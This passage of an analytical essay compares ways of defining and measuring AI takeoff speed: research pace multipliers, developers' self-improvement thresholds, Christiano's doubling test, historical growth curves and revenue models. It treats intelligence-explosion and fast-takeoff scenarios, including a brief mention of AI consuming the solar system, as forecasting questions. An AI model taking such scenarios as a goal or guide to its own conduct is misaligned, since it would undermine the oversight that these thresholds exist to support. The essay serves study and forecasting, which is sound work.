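On the slow view, AI can't improve itself that quickly with better software alone. The feedback loop also requires automating the physical side of AI development, such as making chips. Progress therefore starts to accelerate before AI can do all scientific thinking, and people outside the AI companies see early signs. The world still becomes unrecognisable by today's standards within only a few years.

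The third curve shows no takeoff. Research speeds up modestly, or AI only keeps it at its old pace when it would otherwise have stagnated. In the second case, the multiplier is 1 compared with the past but could be much higher compared with a world without AI. Cotra's measure would show nothing unusual even though AI was doing most of the research.

The figures below are invented and follow Cotra's fast view. The pace is constant within each half-year, and the totals are in reference years of progress since the start of 2028.

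| Period | Pace of AI research | Total years, AI research | Pace of physical technology | Total years, physical technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2028 | 4x | 2 | 1x | 0.5 |
| Second half of 2028 | 20x | 12 | 1x | 1 |
| First half of 2029 | 40x | 32 | 4x | 3 |
| Second half of 2029 | 10x | 37 | 100x | 53 |

At the end of 2028, AI research has made 12 years of progress in one calendar year, while physical technology has made only one. A year later, physical technology is progressing faster than AI research, which has slowed because the algorithms are approaching their limits. Engineers are still putting the earlier gains to use. An observer who followed only AI research would conclude that the takeoff was fading during the half-year when it was most dramatic.

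The gap could last years instead of months. Chan and colleagues point out that even generally superhuman AI may not accelerate technology much, because experiments take time, new materials need supply chains and regulators must approve the results. Cotra's measure is therefore closer to what people outside the labs will notice, but it gives them less warning if takeoff is fast.

Multipliers can also differ between kinds of AI research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warns that automation may speed up work on AI capabilities more than work on safety. Suppose the two fields have kept pace until now, and then capabilities research runs at 10x for a year while safety research runs at 3x. Safety would end the year seven reference years behind. If both ran at 10x, safety would not fall behind, but the headline figure would still be 10x.

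### Thresholds in developers' safety policies

Some AI companies already use pace multipliers to decide when a model requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. This threshold doesn't define a pace, because nobody has specified how much faster such an assistant would make the research.

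A model meets the Critical threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes a "generational" improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shortened time, and the company must be able to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI says it will halt further development at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

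*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a LessWrong post, objects that the framework doesn't define "generational improvement" or "several months", and that outsiders took no part in evaluating self-improvement for GPT-5.5. It also argues that both tests come too late. The arithmetic supports this for the pace test. If "several months" means four and each generation takes four weeks, OpenAI will have made about four generational improvements before it can confirm that it should have stopped.

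The post proposes halting when AI can complete tasks that take people two months, with a 50% success rate. This would replace the pace of progress with a level of ability as the trigger, and a developer can test for that level before the acceleration has happened. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so someone would need to build a much harder set of tests first.

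The thresholds may soon change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, still assessed the company's Astra model under the framework and designated it the first to reach a Critical level, though in cybersecurity, not self-improvement.

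Anthropic sets a lower threshold, which the LessWrong post gives as a 2x acceleration instead of 5x. The acceleration must also come from AI, so faster progress from new data centres or more hiring doesn't count. In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross this threshold and was "not close" to being able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers. This is Anthropic's judgement of its own model, and outsiders lack the internal data to check it.

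### Did AI speed up AI between 2024 and 2026?

Public data seems at first to contradict Anthropic's conclusion. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single score. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward, an increase of about 90% in the rate. METR's time horizons, the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, have also grown faster. According to Chan and colleagues, they used to double about every seven months and have doubled about every three months since 2024.

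These figures imply multipliers of 1.9 and 2.3, but they don't identify a cause. The timing makes AI an unlikely cause, since it wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025, nine months after the break in Epoch's trend. New methods for training models to reason and growth in compute are more plausible explanations, though the index can't separate their effects.

If AI assistance were now having a large effect, one might expect a second break in the trend as AI took over most of the coding. No second break is visible in Epoch's more recent estimate, which uses data up to September 2026 and puts progress at about 14 points a year since September 2024. AI may still be contributing by making up for ideas having become harder to find, as in one version of Cotra's no-takeoff view.

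Suppose, for illustration, that the index would now rise by 13 points a year without any help from AI.

| Comparison for a pace of 15 points a year | Reference pace | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| With the trend before April 2024 | 8 | 1.9 |
| With 2025 | 15 | 1.0 |
| With the same year without AI | 13 | 1.15 |

Epoch's finding and Anthropic's can therefore both be correct. The choice of reference period would also affect the other thresholds on this index. METR's survey uses the years up to the start of 2024, before the break, so its 3x would mean about 24 points a year. OpenAI's reference year is 2024, when the index rose at the old pace for about a quarter of the year and at the new pace for the rest, so five times that year's average pace would be about 66 points a year.

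The multiplier depends just as much on the index used to measure progress. If time horizons keep doubling every three months, progress measured in doublings is constant and the multiplier stays at 1, but progress measured in hours added to the horizon is 16 times as great each year as the year before. Estimates of the doubling time also differ. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months instead of three, which lowers the multiplier from 2.3 to 1.75, below a 2x threshold.

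Measuring how much AI contributes requires looking at the research process itself. OpenAI logs 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). This doesn't mean that research goes four times as fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that research output usually gains less than the tasks people do, because labour is only one of the inputs.

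The same paper estimates that for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, AI would have to contribute the equivalent of about 15% more research effort with each additional point on Epoch's index. A rough calculation from the last two years suggests that the true figure is lower, though the paper says this is uncertain.

*TasteVal* (2026), which compares how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments, suggests that the gap may be closing. Better choices yield more progress from the same amount of computing. This gain doubled with every 15.7 points on Epoch's index before GPT-5.2, and has doubled with every 4.6 points since. The 15% threshold corresponds to a doubling about every 4.5 points, so the recent rate is almost exactly at the threshold, though its margin of error extends to both sides.

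But that comparison assumes that AI directs all of a laboratory's experiments and that better results on the test carry over to real research at the same rate. If AI directs only a tenth of the spending on experiments, the effect is about a tenth as large. Help Net Security reports that agents at OpenAI now help write code and run experiments, but researchers still seldom use them for high-level planning.

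## Economic growth as the measure: which trend is extended

Rohin Shah's GDP axis compares world output with its own past and allows three verdicts. If output keeps growing at its old exponential rate, there is no takeoff. If each doubling takes somewhat less time than the last, the takeoff is slow. If the curve breaks, the takeoff is hard. Suppose three economies all start with a doubling time of 20 years:

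- no takeoff: 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 years
- slow takeoff: 20, 14, 10, 7, 5 years
- hard takeoff: 20, 20, 20, 1, 0.1 years

These sequences are easy to tell apart because they are extreme. Actual growth rates vary from year to year, so a forecaster needs one threshold between no takeoff and a slow takeoff, and another between a slow takeoff and a hard one.

Barnett puts the lower threshold at growth of about 30% in a year, at which output doubles in roughly two years and eight months. But *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* also describes "no takeoff" as the belief that output will never double within a year, which implies a threshold of 100%. An economy that settled at 50% a year would count as a takeoff under the first threshold but not the second. The 30% figure seems more useful, since growth of 50% a year would be an obvious change to anyone living through it.

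### Grace's unit: years of past progress

Katja Grace measures the size of "a break in the curve" in years of progress at the earlier pace. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, from her research group AI Impacts, gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of earlier progress. AI Impacts uses judgement to decide how to extend the earlier trend.

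That judgement can greatly change how large a discontinuity appears. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the power of explosives relative to TNT rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and that the first nuclear weapons then reached about 4,500. If the old trend was exponential, it doubled every 500 years, and the jump equalled about 5,600 years of progress. If it was linear, the jump equalled about three million years. Nuclear weapons are a large discontinuity either way, but a smaller jump can count as a discontinuity under one trend and not the other.

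The steamship *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, is such a case. Grace had no full record of the largest ships, so she compared it with British warships. It was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola that would reach infinite size in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The hyperbolic trend did not continue, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for some forty years.

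AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* measures jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate, counting 10 to 100 years as moderate and more than 100 as large. It found 88 jumps of at least ten years in 38 trends, but only ten events produced a large jump that clearly departed from the earlier trend. If world output normally grows by 3% a year and then doubles in one year, it makes about 23 years of progress in that year and ends up 22 years ahead, which is only a moderate discontinuity. To count as large, output would have to jump about nineteenfold.

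A change in the growth rate is also harder to measure than a sudden jump. If growth rises from 3% to 19% and stays there, output is barely ahead of the old trend on the first day but almost 20 years ahead after four years. Grace notes that many of her historical jumps were the start of faster progress. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose quickly for two years after physicists found a new family of them in 1986.

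### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a threshold between slow and fast takeoff in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. The four-year interval must end by the time the one-year interval begins. If the two could overlap, every takeoff would count as slow, because any one-year doubling in a growing economy also lies inside a four-year interval in which output at least doubles.

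Christiano's main reason for expecting a slow takeoff is that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one. That AI would be extremely valuable, so people would use it, and economic growth would reach 30% a year before it reached 3,000%. Developers are trying to make AI useful, and when many people work on improving something, it usually gets better gradually.

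Human evolution seems to be a counterexample, because humans have vastly more influence than chimpanzees despite a small evolutionary distance. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, and AI Impacts makes a similar point. AI Impacts also addresses the worry that a company could copy a new AI onto a million machines overnight. It argues that software companies have always been able to do this, but each copy usually replaces a slightly worse program that people already had.

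Yudkowsky objects that similar technology need not have similar effects. An AI built on 19 of the 20 necessary insights might have almost none of the final system's influence, rather than 95% of it. In his main scenario, growth stays at about 5% until everybody dies. He is therefore willing to predict that no four-year doubling of output will come before a one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system within days counts as a one-year doubling. The test captures the disagreement about what weaker systems will do in the world well, but is less good at capturing what each man fears. Christiano still gives about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

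### How smooth a curve must be to pass

A smooth curve can fail Christiano's test. Let Y be world output, and suppose that it grows according to

dY/dt = aY^(1+e)

where a and e are positive constants. The growth rate is then aY^e, so it rises as the economy gets larger, and e determines how steeply. The time output takes to go from Y to 2Y is

(1 − 2^(−e)) / (a e Y^e)

Replacing Y with 2Y for the next doubling divides this time by 2^e, so each doubling takes 2^(−e) times as long as the one before. The doubling just before the first one-year doubling therefore lasted 2^e years. The economy passes if that is four years or less, so e can be at most 2. Growth was slower before then, so no earlier interval can pass if this one fails.

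The last column gives the time from growth of 3% a year to the start of the one-year doubling.

| e | Each doubling compared with the last | Doubling before the 1-year one | Verdict | Years from 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% as long | 1.4 years | slow | about 63 |
| 1 | half as long | 2 years | slow | about 31 |
| 2 | a quarter as long | 4 years | slow, just | about 15 |
| 3 | an eighth as long | 8 years | fast | about 10 |

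The curve with e = 3 has no kink, and someone who knew the formula could predict every point on it. But output rises by only about 65% in the four years before the one-year doubling, so the curve counts as a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. Going by Shah's verdicts, it would count as slow, since the doubling times shorten without a break.

A takeoff can also count as slow under this test when growth jumps away from its trend twice. Suppose growth has been 3% a year for decades, jumps overnight to 19%, stays there for four years and then jumps to 100%. Output doubles in four years and then in one, so the takeoff counts as slow.

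Christiano adds that an eight-year doubling should similarly come before a two-year one. On the smooth curves this is equivalent to the four-year test, because only the ratio between the two doubling times matters. The two tests give different results in the economy that breaks twice. There, the first two-year doubling begins some 16 months before growth jumps to 100%, and output has risen by only about 86% in the eight years before that doubling begins. Because the same future is slow by the four-year test but fast by the eight-year test, a bet on takeoff speed should specify the pair of intervals.

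### Why people object to "slow"

Christiano claims that a slower takeoff means AI has more impact sooner. Suppose superintelligence arrives at the start of 2044 in two worlds that had the same output at the start of 2032. In the first, output grows by 3% a year and ends up 1.4 times as large. In the second, output doubles in the first eight years and again in the next four, so it ends up four times as large. The second world has the slow takeoff, and AI has changed it far more by the time superintelligence arrives.

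Yudkowsky called this way of putting it disingenuous because it holds the arrival date fixed. He thinks the slow path would start to rise only a little before the fast one peaks, and would peak later. In that case, the impact comes earlier relative to superintelligence but may come later relative to today. However, Christiano's claim doesn't require superintelligence to arrive later, and Raemon expects a smooth takeoff to get there sooner.

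The test does not measure how long an economy takes to go from present growth to a one-year doubling. Among the smooth curves in the table, the slow takeoffs take longer than the fast ones. But an economy that grows by 3% a year until 2100 and then doubles in a year has a fast takeoff, even though it reaches that doubling decades later than several of the slow ones.

Astral Codex Ten also considers "slow" a misnomer, and compares AI progress to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. One commenter on *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* remembered people citing Christiano as the sensible, gradual alternative to Yudkowsky, although his slow takeoff was supposed to resemble the industrial revolution at a hundred times the speed, which would take 18 months if the industrial revolution took 150 years. Another commenter thought Christiano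 had expected more like five to ten years.

Raemon's preferred words, "smooth" and "sharp", have problems too. A commenter pointed out that a smooth takeoff can be short. If superintelligence needed only about three times as much training compute as the first transformative AI, the two might arrive a year apart with no break in the trend. Someone else objected that "smooth" still sounds as if ordinary people would have time to understand and control the takeoff. The most practical suggestion was to state the duration instead, as in a "months-long" or "decades-long" takeoff, though this still requires defining when the takeoff starts and ends.

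### The test applied to history

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) examined past growth to assess whether a fast takeoff would be unprecedented. It used estimates of gross world product (GWP) from Wikipedia, most of which come from the economist Brad DeLong. At each date, it checked how long output had taken to double and whether an earlier doubling, completed before that one began, had taken at most four times as long. This extends Christiano's test from a one-year doubling to a doubling of any length.

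Two doublings of output fail the test because no earlier doubling had taken four times as long or less. Output doubled in the thousand years from 4000 to 3000 BC, but it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 to 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, and there is no record of an earlier doubling that took 24,000 years or less. The records for that period are sparse, but AI Impacts found that at the pace just before 10,000 BC, output would have taken about 45,000 years to double.

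Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before, so this period technically passes the test. It passes only because output had peaked earlier, and the 1,200 years ending in 1200 do contain a doubling. Output fell between 1100 and 1300, so the later growth looks more like a recovery than a takeoff.

The industrial revolution does not appear among the exceptions. Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* makes it easy to see why, since it lists how long world output took to double each time since the year 0, also from DeLong's figures:

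1000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15, 20 years

The steepest acceleration is the fall in doubling time from 600 years to 200, a factor of three. From the first doubling to the eighth, which ended in 1975, each took on average about 55% as long as the one before. In the equation above, that gives an e of about 0.87, well under the limit of 2. A takeoff that Christiano calls fast would therefore have to be more abrupt than the industrial revolution, relative to the growth before it.

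The check is weaker than it looks because the output figures for most of history are largely population estimates. Hanson explains that DeLong built the long series by joining standard figures for world product to older figures for population. Both exceptions fall in the period with the poorest data, and a moderate error could remove them or create new ones. The data since 1500 are better but cover only about eight doublings. It is reasonable to conclude from this record that a fast takeoff would be unusual, but counting past doublings is a much weaker basis for estimating its probability.

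### Constant growth

The most obvious trend to extend is the growth of the past few generations. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, by Davidson, finds that the growth rate has been roughly constant since about 1900 and attributes this to the end of a feedback loop. For most of history, more ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. From about 1880, richer populations had fewer children instead. AI could restore the loop if it substitutes well enough for human labour, because extra output could then pay for more AI workers, which would produce more ideas and more output.

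Growth has arguably fallen since the middle of the twentieth century. A commenter on *Hyperbolic growth* pointed out that world output grew by about 6% a year in 1965 but by only about 3.5% three doublings later. Apart from rare fluctuations, growth had previously always been faster after three doublings, so it might already have peaked. Christiano replied that his figures leave out the value of new kinds of goods and so show lower growth than the official ones, but he hoped the broad picture was the same. Even in his figures, each doubling since 1975 has taken longer than the one that ended that year, which took 15 years.

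Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* gives a reason to doubt that AI would restore the loop. In models of full automation, capital includes machines and AI workers, and output depends only on capital raised to a power α. Growth accelerates towards infinity if α is above 1, but diminishing returns eventually slow growth if α is even slightly below 1. The paper therefore argues that forecasts of explosive growth depend on a "knife edge".

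However, "eventually" can mean a long time. With α at 0.9, and ignoring wear and tear, each doubling of capital lowers its growth rate by about 7%. If capital began growing at 30% a year, it would have to increase about a thousandfold before its growth rate fell to 15%. The objection is therefore a good argument against infinite output, but a weak one against several years of growth above Barnett's threshold.

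### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson (1998) divides the past two million years into three modes of growth: hunting, farming and industry. Growth is exponential within each mode, so doubling times stay constant until a new mode takes over. Each mode multiplied world product by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before. Hanson takes this as weak evidence that within a century another mode might appear with a doubling time measured in days. His message announcing an early version of the paper, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), suggested more cautiously that the next mode might double the economy in anywhere from a month to four years, compared with 15 years at the time.

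Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* suggests how such a change could come about. In its abstract, computers at first do only the few jobs where they have the largest advantage, which makes the remaining human work more valuable and raises wages. Later, computers do most jobs, and their competition with human workers can push wages down. By then, the economy can add workers about as fast as it can build machines, and Barnett reports Hanson's view that output could double within months.

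Whether a new growth mode would be fast or slow by Christiano's test depends on its doubling time. If, for example, the old economy keeps doubling every 15 years while a tiny new sector doubles much faster, the new sector will be too small to notice in their combined output for a long time.

| New sector doubles every | Rise in world output in the 4 years before the first 1-year doubling | Christiano's test |
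|---|---|---|
| month | 20% | fast |
| 6 months | 77% | fast |
| 8 months | about 150% | slow |
| 2 years | no 1-year doubling ever occurs | no verdict |

The line between fast and slow falls at about seven months, inside Hanson's range. In the last row, growth approaches 41% a year, which counts as a takeoff under Barnett's 30% threshold but not under his other threshold. The sum leaves out any interaction between the sectors. Hanson found that farming replaced hunting, whereas industry complemented farming, which made the industrial revolution a smoother transition.

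This fits Christiano's remark that apparent breaks arise when a small group outgrows the rest of the world for a long time and becomes large enough to accelerate the total. He imagined an automated part of the economy that doubles every one or two years. When it made up 10% of the economy, it would add about five percentage points to growth, and about ten a year or two later. He thought this was still unlikely to produce a fast takeoff by his definition. The table supports him, since a new sector with those doubling times is either well on the slow side of the line or never produces a one-year doubling.

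### The hyperbola and its critics

Hanson's modes and a single accelerating curve can describe the same history. *A note on historical economic growth*, by Holden Karnofsky, observes that growth has been dramatically faster since the industrial revolution, a much shorter period than the one before it, and that either continuous acceleration or a new mode could explain this. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* makes the same point about a graph of world GDP over 10,000 years. Growth is continuous in that it follows one hyperbolic trend, but also discontinuous in that the industrial revolution was sudden on a scale of millennia.

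David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) fits a formal model to the accelerating curve. The model lets the growth rate depend on the level of output and adds random shocks, so it yields a range of possible futures. Given output in 2019, it is essentially inevitable in the model that output becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047. Roodman calls this implausible but doesn't think it discredits the approach. If the model also includes natural resources, output no longer becomes infinite, and explosive growth can lead to a collapse. He concludes that the world economy may tend towards instability in the long run.

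The latest version, Roodman (2026), gives the same median year and reports that most past observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. Only about a fifth should fall there if history were as random as the model assumes, so the close fit also suggests that the predicted ranges are too wide. Roodman adds that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. In the equation above, growth is constant only if e is exactly zero, so the steady growth of the last century also needs a special explanation, and the "knife edge" is at least as much a problem for constant-growth models.

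In *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines*, Kokotajlo took measurements from Roodman's graph. On the median path, output reaches ten times its 2019 level around 2040, having doubled since about 2037. That would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, since a three-year doubling comes well before the explosion. But Kokotajlo also found that the model has a poor record. Output grew faster before 1970, and slower afterwards, than the model would have predicted, and in recent decades its predicted date for the explosion has kept moving later.

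Forecasters were extending accelerating curves long before Roodman. Open Philanthropy traces this work to 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended world population along a hyperbola that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Open Philanthropy also notes that some earlier slowdowns ended in a burst of innovation, so the recent one doesn't prove that acceleration is over.

Ben Garfinkel disputes that past growth was hyperbolic. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, he tests the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy (the case e = 1) from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. He found very little support for it. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book, and the better archaeological data were, if anything,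 weakly at odds with the hypothesis. He considers a single transition to faster growth around the industrial revolution at least as consistent with the evidence, which would give much less reason to expect another transition.

Christiano accepted much of this in the discussion below the post. If the population estimate for AD 1 were off by a factor of 1.5, that would be enough to change the inferred growth rate for the next 1,500 years, and the real error could easily be larger. But he argued that discarding bad data removes one reason to believe in continuous acceleration without adding any reason to believe in jumps. A series of three exponentials also has more adjustable numbers than a single accelerating curve, and he thought it fitted the period after 1500 "terribly". Another commenter gave simplicity less weight and found it easier to tell a concrete story about jumps.

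Garfinkel seems right about the ancient data, and his criticism also weakens the AI Impacts check, which relies on similar figures. Christiano has a stronger case for the centuries since 1500. Growth clearly accelerated for about four centuries, but it has not accelerated in the last several decades. A forecaster who extends the longer trend will predict explosive growth, while one who extends the more recent trend will predict growth of 3% a year.

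### The same growth rate under different trends

Suppose world output really does double between 2037 and 2040, an average growth rate of 26% a year.

| Trend extended | Growth it implies for the late 2030s | Verdict on a doubling in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant growth | about 3% | a break, with 23 years of growth in three |
| Decline since the 1960s | less than 3% | a larger break |
| Hanson's modes | about 5%, or at least 19% if a new mode has begun | the start of a new mode |
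| Roodman's median path | about 26% | exactly on trend |

The economy and its AI are the same in every row. Barnett defines a takeoff as continuous if events follow the extrapolated past, so the takeoff is continuous in the last row but not in the first.

The discontinuity measure can give an equally strange result if growth does not speed up. At 3% a year, output in 2040 would be less than twice its 2019 level, whereas on Roodman's median path it would be ten times as large. Growth of 3% is therefore no takeoff if the trend is recent growth, but a large shortfall if the trend is the hyperbola. Christiano's test avoids this problem because it compares one doubling with another and doesn't depend on an expected trend. This is its main advantage over the discontinuity measure, but its fixed ratio of four to one is arbitrary.

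### Growth now, and what forecasters expect

World output has recently grown by a little over 3% a year, a rate that doubles it in slightly more than 20 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19% a year, about six times the present rate. World output therefore shows no takeoff by any definition in this section. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated output growth as neutral evidence in June 2026.

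Metaculus, a website where users forecast future events, has a live question on Christiano's test, *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018), which closes in 2030 and is scheduled to resolve in 2050. The community's forecast was 57% in both April and September 2025, with a little over 220 forecasters. The community's forecast on another Metaculus question, *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), was 61%, with 45 forecasters.

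These figures are hard to reconcile with another forecast on the same site. *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (WilliamKiely, 2020) asks whether this will happen before 2050, and in October 2025 forecasters gave it a 43% chance. A four-year doubling that precedes a one-year doubling would count, so it can't be more likely than 43% by the same date. People probably answer Christiano's question assuming that output will at some point double that quickly. On that reading, the forecasts imply roughly a 25% chance of a slow takeoff before 2050, an 18% chance of a fast one and a 57% chance of neither, though different people answered the two questions.

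Forecasters are also divided on whether human-level AI would cause a takeoff in output at all. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) asks whether output would grow by at least 30% in any of the following 15 years, and the forecast in October 2025 was 58%. That leaves a 42% chance of something very close to Barnett's "no takeoff" even with human-level AI. On a related Metaculus question, the median forecast for the first year in which output exceeds its previous peak by 30% was January 2055, with a range from 2035 to 2123.

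Some people who expect AI to advance very quickly expect little effect on economic output beforehand. A commenter on Raemon's post thinks smooth progress is quite likely to produce superintelligence before 2029, but doubts that world output would grow by even 25% a year before AI was far beyond human ability. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* rejects output as a measure altogether.

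## Why economic output can miss or lag behind a takeoff

AI adds little to world output while it is a small part of the economy, however fast it grows. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, argues that AI could therefore improve gradually for years, have no major effect on output until shortly before it transformed the economy, and so still produce a fast takeoff by Christiano's four-year/one-year test.

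### AI output plus human output

The simplest way to check this argument is to treat AI as a perfect substitute for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose people produce a constant 1 unit a year, AI produces a units, and AI output grows by a factor of g each year. Over the next year total output goes from 1 + a to 1 + ga, which is a doubling if a = 1/(g − 2). Four years earlier AI produced only a/g⁴, so in those four years total output grew by a factor of

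(1 + a) / (1 + a/g⁴)

The takeoff is slow by Christiano's test if this factor is at least 2.

| Yearly growth factor of AI output (g) | AI output when the first 1-year doubling starts | Rise in total output in the 4 years before | Christiano's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 185% | slow |
| 3 | 1 | 98% | fast, just |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | fast |
| 10 | 0.125 | 12.5% | fast |

The line between slow and fast takeoff falls just below threefold annual AI growth, or at about 3.2-fold if human output also grows by 3% a year. Hanson's tiny new sector had a similar limit of one doubling every seven months, which is a little more than threefold growth a year. Steady AI growth well above that pace gives a fast takeoff, even though the model has no sudden jumps. The companion test, which requires an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, is stricter. With constant human output, its limit is about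 1.7-fold annual growth, a pace at which output never doubles within a single year.

One participant in the discussion preferred to let AI's value double every year, because this seemed to match a one-year doubling of output. But when g is 2 in this model, the human part of the economy stays constant, so total output always grows by a little less than a factor of 2.

A long reply below the post appears to be Christiano's, because its author mentions the 30% chance he gave to a fast takeoff when he first wrote about the test. He used the additive model and thought AI output was already more than tripling each year. He had raised his chance of a fast takeoff to 40–50%, but nearly all of that probability was in scenarios close to the line between slow and fast. He gave less than 10% to a sudden leap.

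Christiano expects a slower takeoff than the model implies, mainly because AI and people are complementary, meaning that they produce more together than they would separately. Suppose people alone produce 1, AI alone produces a, and working together adds 2√a, so total output is 1 + a + 2√a. When a is 1, they produce 4 together instead of 2. AI therefore adds a lot to output while it is still weak. If a quadruples each year (g = 4), output rises by about 167% in the four years before the first one-year doubling, compared with 50% without the added 2√a. The highest g that still gives a slow takeoff rises from about 3 to 5.6.

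This level of complementarity is only an illustration, and people disagree about the true level. Christiano gives perhaps a 30% chance that AI's weakness at long tasks, one source of complementarity, will be enough to make the takeoff unambiguously slow. Another commenter thinks complementarity is low enough to ignore, but says he would expect a slow takeoff if he changed his mind.

In his reply, Christiano also argues that capital and investment could slow AI progress. AI research needs new computers and large training runs, so doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the results. AI has grown quickly partly because companies spend much more on it each year, and those increases become harder once they are spending hundreds of billions.

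Christiano also sees reasons for a faster takeoff. Only a small minority of people work on AI research, but most AI systems might. If half of all AI labour went into improving AI, progress could accelerate once AI did as much work as a few million people, even though the world has billions of workers. The growth factor g would then rise while AI was still a tiny part of the economy. He concludes that some plausible ways of measuring output would show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, and that the result may depend on how much value one gives to AI research compared with other work.

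### AI companies' revenue

Christiano thought the biggest uncertainty was how much revenue AI would earn before it became transformative. If that revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year, he considered a slow takeoff very likely by his test. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend heavily on how one valued speculative investment in AI.

The leading companies have recently grown faster than the model's threefold limit. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Axios reported a figure near $70 billion in September 2026 in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). That figure is uncertain because Axios relied on unnamed sources and The Business Times had reported just over $40 billion six weeks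 earlier.

Anthropic's revenue run rate was above $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter, according to Clubic's *It surprised us* (2026). At that rate, they roughly tripled in three months.

Taken at face value, the two companies' revenue is a little over 0.1% of world output. Suppose AI output starts at 0.1% of human output and grows fourfold a year. It would raise total output by about 0.3% in the first year, 1.2% in the second, 5% in the third, 18% in the fourth and 61% in the fifth. The first one-year doubling would start about four and a half years from now. For the first two years, AI's contribution would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary upswing.

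Output statistics count value added rather than revenue. If a company sells $10 billion of AI services and pays $6 billion of that to rent computers, it adds $4 billion, and the owner of the computers accounts for the rest. Adding up both companies' revenue would count the $6 billion twice. AI sales may also replace other spending. A publisher that drops a $1 million translation contract for a $100,000 AI service increases AI revenue, but the economy gains only if the translators find other useful work.

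Revenue can also be much smaller than the benefit to customers. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky pointed out that if several companies offer a similar coding tool, competition may hold down their earnings even as the tool improves. A laboratory makes no sale when it uses its best system for its own research, and that use would matter most in a takeoff driven by AI research.

These differences change the level of AI output more than its growth. If value added were always a third of revenue, g would stay the same, and fourfold annual growth would make up the difference in less than ten months. The test's result would change only if the proportion changed over time, for example because competition increased.

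A more important doubt is whether such growth can last. AI output must grow 500-fold to go from 0.1% of human output to half of it. The four largest technology companies planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. If that tripled three times, it would reach nearly $20 trillion a year, a large share of world output. Christiano's expectation that investment will slow therefore seems sound, though AI could keep growing if better algorithms made up for the slowdown.

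### How price indexes hide cheap goods

Statisticians weight software, haircuts and houses by price to combine them into a single figure, so goods that become extremely cheap count for very little.

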